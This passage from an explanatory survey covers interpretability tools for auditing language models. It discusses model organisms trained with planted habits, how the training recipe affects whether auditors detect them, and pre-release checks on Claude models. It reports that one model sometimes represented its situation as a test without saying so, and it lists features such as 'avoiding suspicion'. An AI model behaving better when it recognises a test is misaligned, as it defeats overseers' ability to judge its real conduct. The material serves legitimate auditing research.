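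The secret-word test may be unusually easy in another way. Karvonen and colleagues, who found that activation oracles did not help with the unplanted behaviour in CHIVE, suggest that a planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min" in Gemma's programming error, so nothing looks out of place. Karvonen and colleagues got the same negative result with other AI agents, and again after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

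### How the training recipe affects the result

*AuditBench* showed that the same behaviour can be easy or hard to find, depending on how researchers plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically with model organisms, which are models with planted faults. They trained each of 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

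The researchers then trained 96 more models on answers written by models that already had one of the habits. On average, an auditor with an activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for these copies, although both showed it at similar rates. When the original model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the auditor identified the habit in only 5.6% of cases for its copies. The researchers suspect that the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model, while the copies learn the habit from more ordinary answers.

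Adding unrelated data did not reliably make the habits harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, success clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Minder and colleagues found that unrelated data weakened the traces that their activation difference lens detects, so their remedy of adding such data may not work equally well for every tool. The models in the newer study had only about a billion parameters, and larger models may give different results.

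Planting a fault can also damage a model, which may make the fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. These models scored 85.7% as high as the reference model on chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the reference model's. Their general abilities recovered after they were retrained on pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most.

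A test on planted faults can therefore overstate or understate how well a tool works. Developers who calibrate a tool should plant the same fault in several models, using a different method for each, then check that the models show it equally often and compare their general abilities. If the tool finds the fault in only one of these models, the developers have little reason to expect it to work on their own model.

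### Checks before release

Developers now also use these tools on models without planted faults. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes such experiments in its alignment assessment. The researchers used activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence each other and the output.

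They also used natural language autoencoders. One network turns a model's activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed activations. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, this does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions. The researchers therefore checked their case studies in other ways, for example by changing the prompt or inspecting the training data.

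According to the technology site Noqta (2026), the descriptions showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so in its text. A model that recognises a test might behave better there than in real use. This is difficult to confirm because developers cannot remove a model's recognition of a test as simply as they can delete a sentence from a prompt and see what happens.

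The second case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to make generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic examined the model's internals, lists autoencoder features for "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers combined the two kinds of check. They found the features through latent-space analysis, then used gradient attributions, a form of local explanation, to identify which ones had affected a particular response.

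These examples show that internal checks can raise new suspicions about a real model, but they can't give a success rate because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. The CHIVE results are a reason for caution, since natural language autoencoders were among the tools that didn't help there.

### Why the image and language results differ

In studies of both image and language models, faults were much easier to find when investigators had a specific suspicion. People rejected the faulty dog classifier only when they had a warning and a method that tested named concepts, and activation oracles worked best with a list of possible answers. Investigators in both settings also missed available evidence. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could detect faults in maps that looked normal to people, and the *AuditBench* agent overlooked accurate clues.

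But the success rates are not directly comparable. The people in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to decide whether a classifier was fit for use, and some were judging a sound one. The *AuditBench* agent knew a fault existed and had ten guesses. If the researchers had told the 200 participants that every classifier had a shortcut and given them ten guesses, more might have named the right one.

The faults also differ. Many hidden behaviours in language models concern a subject, such as Russia or AI regulation, that a word or feature can identify. A blurred background is a property of the whole picture, so an attribution map cannot identify it. Language models can also have faults of this kind, such as a tendency to trust comments in formal English, and a list of important words might not reveal them.

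Perhaps the most important difference is that the agent could create new inputs, while the people judging the dog classifier had only the explanations they were given. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* generated many varied prompts, which gave them more chances to trigger a behaviour nobody had thought of.

The developers of the comment classifier could likewise have a language model write several thousand harmless comments about different people, places, hobbies and events, in different styles, and see which ones the classifier flags. Attributions could then help them find what the flagged comments have in common. If group names keep appearing, the developers can test their effect by adding and removing them, even though nobody suspected them at the start.
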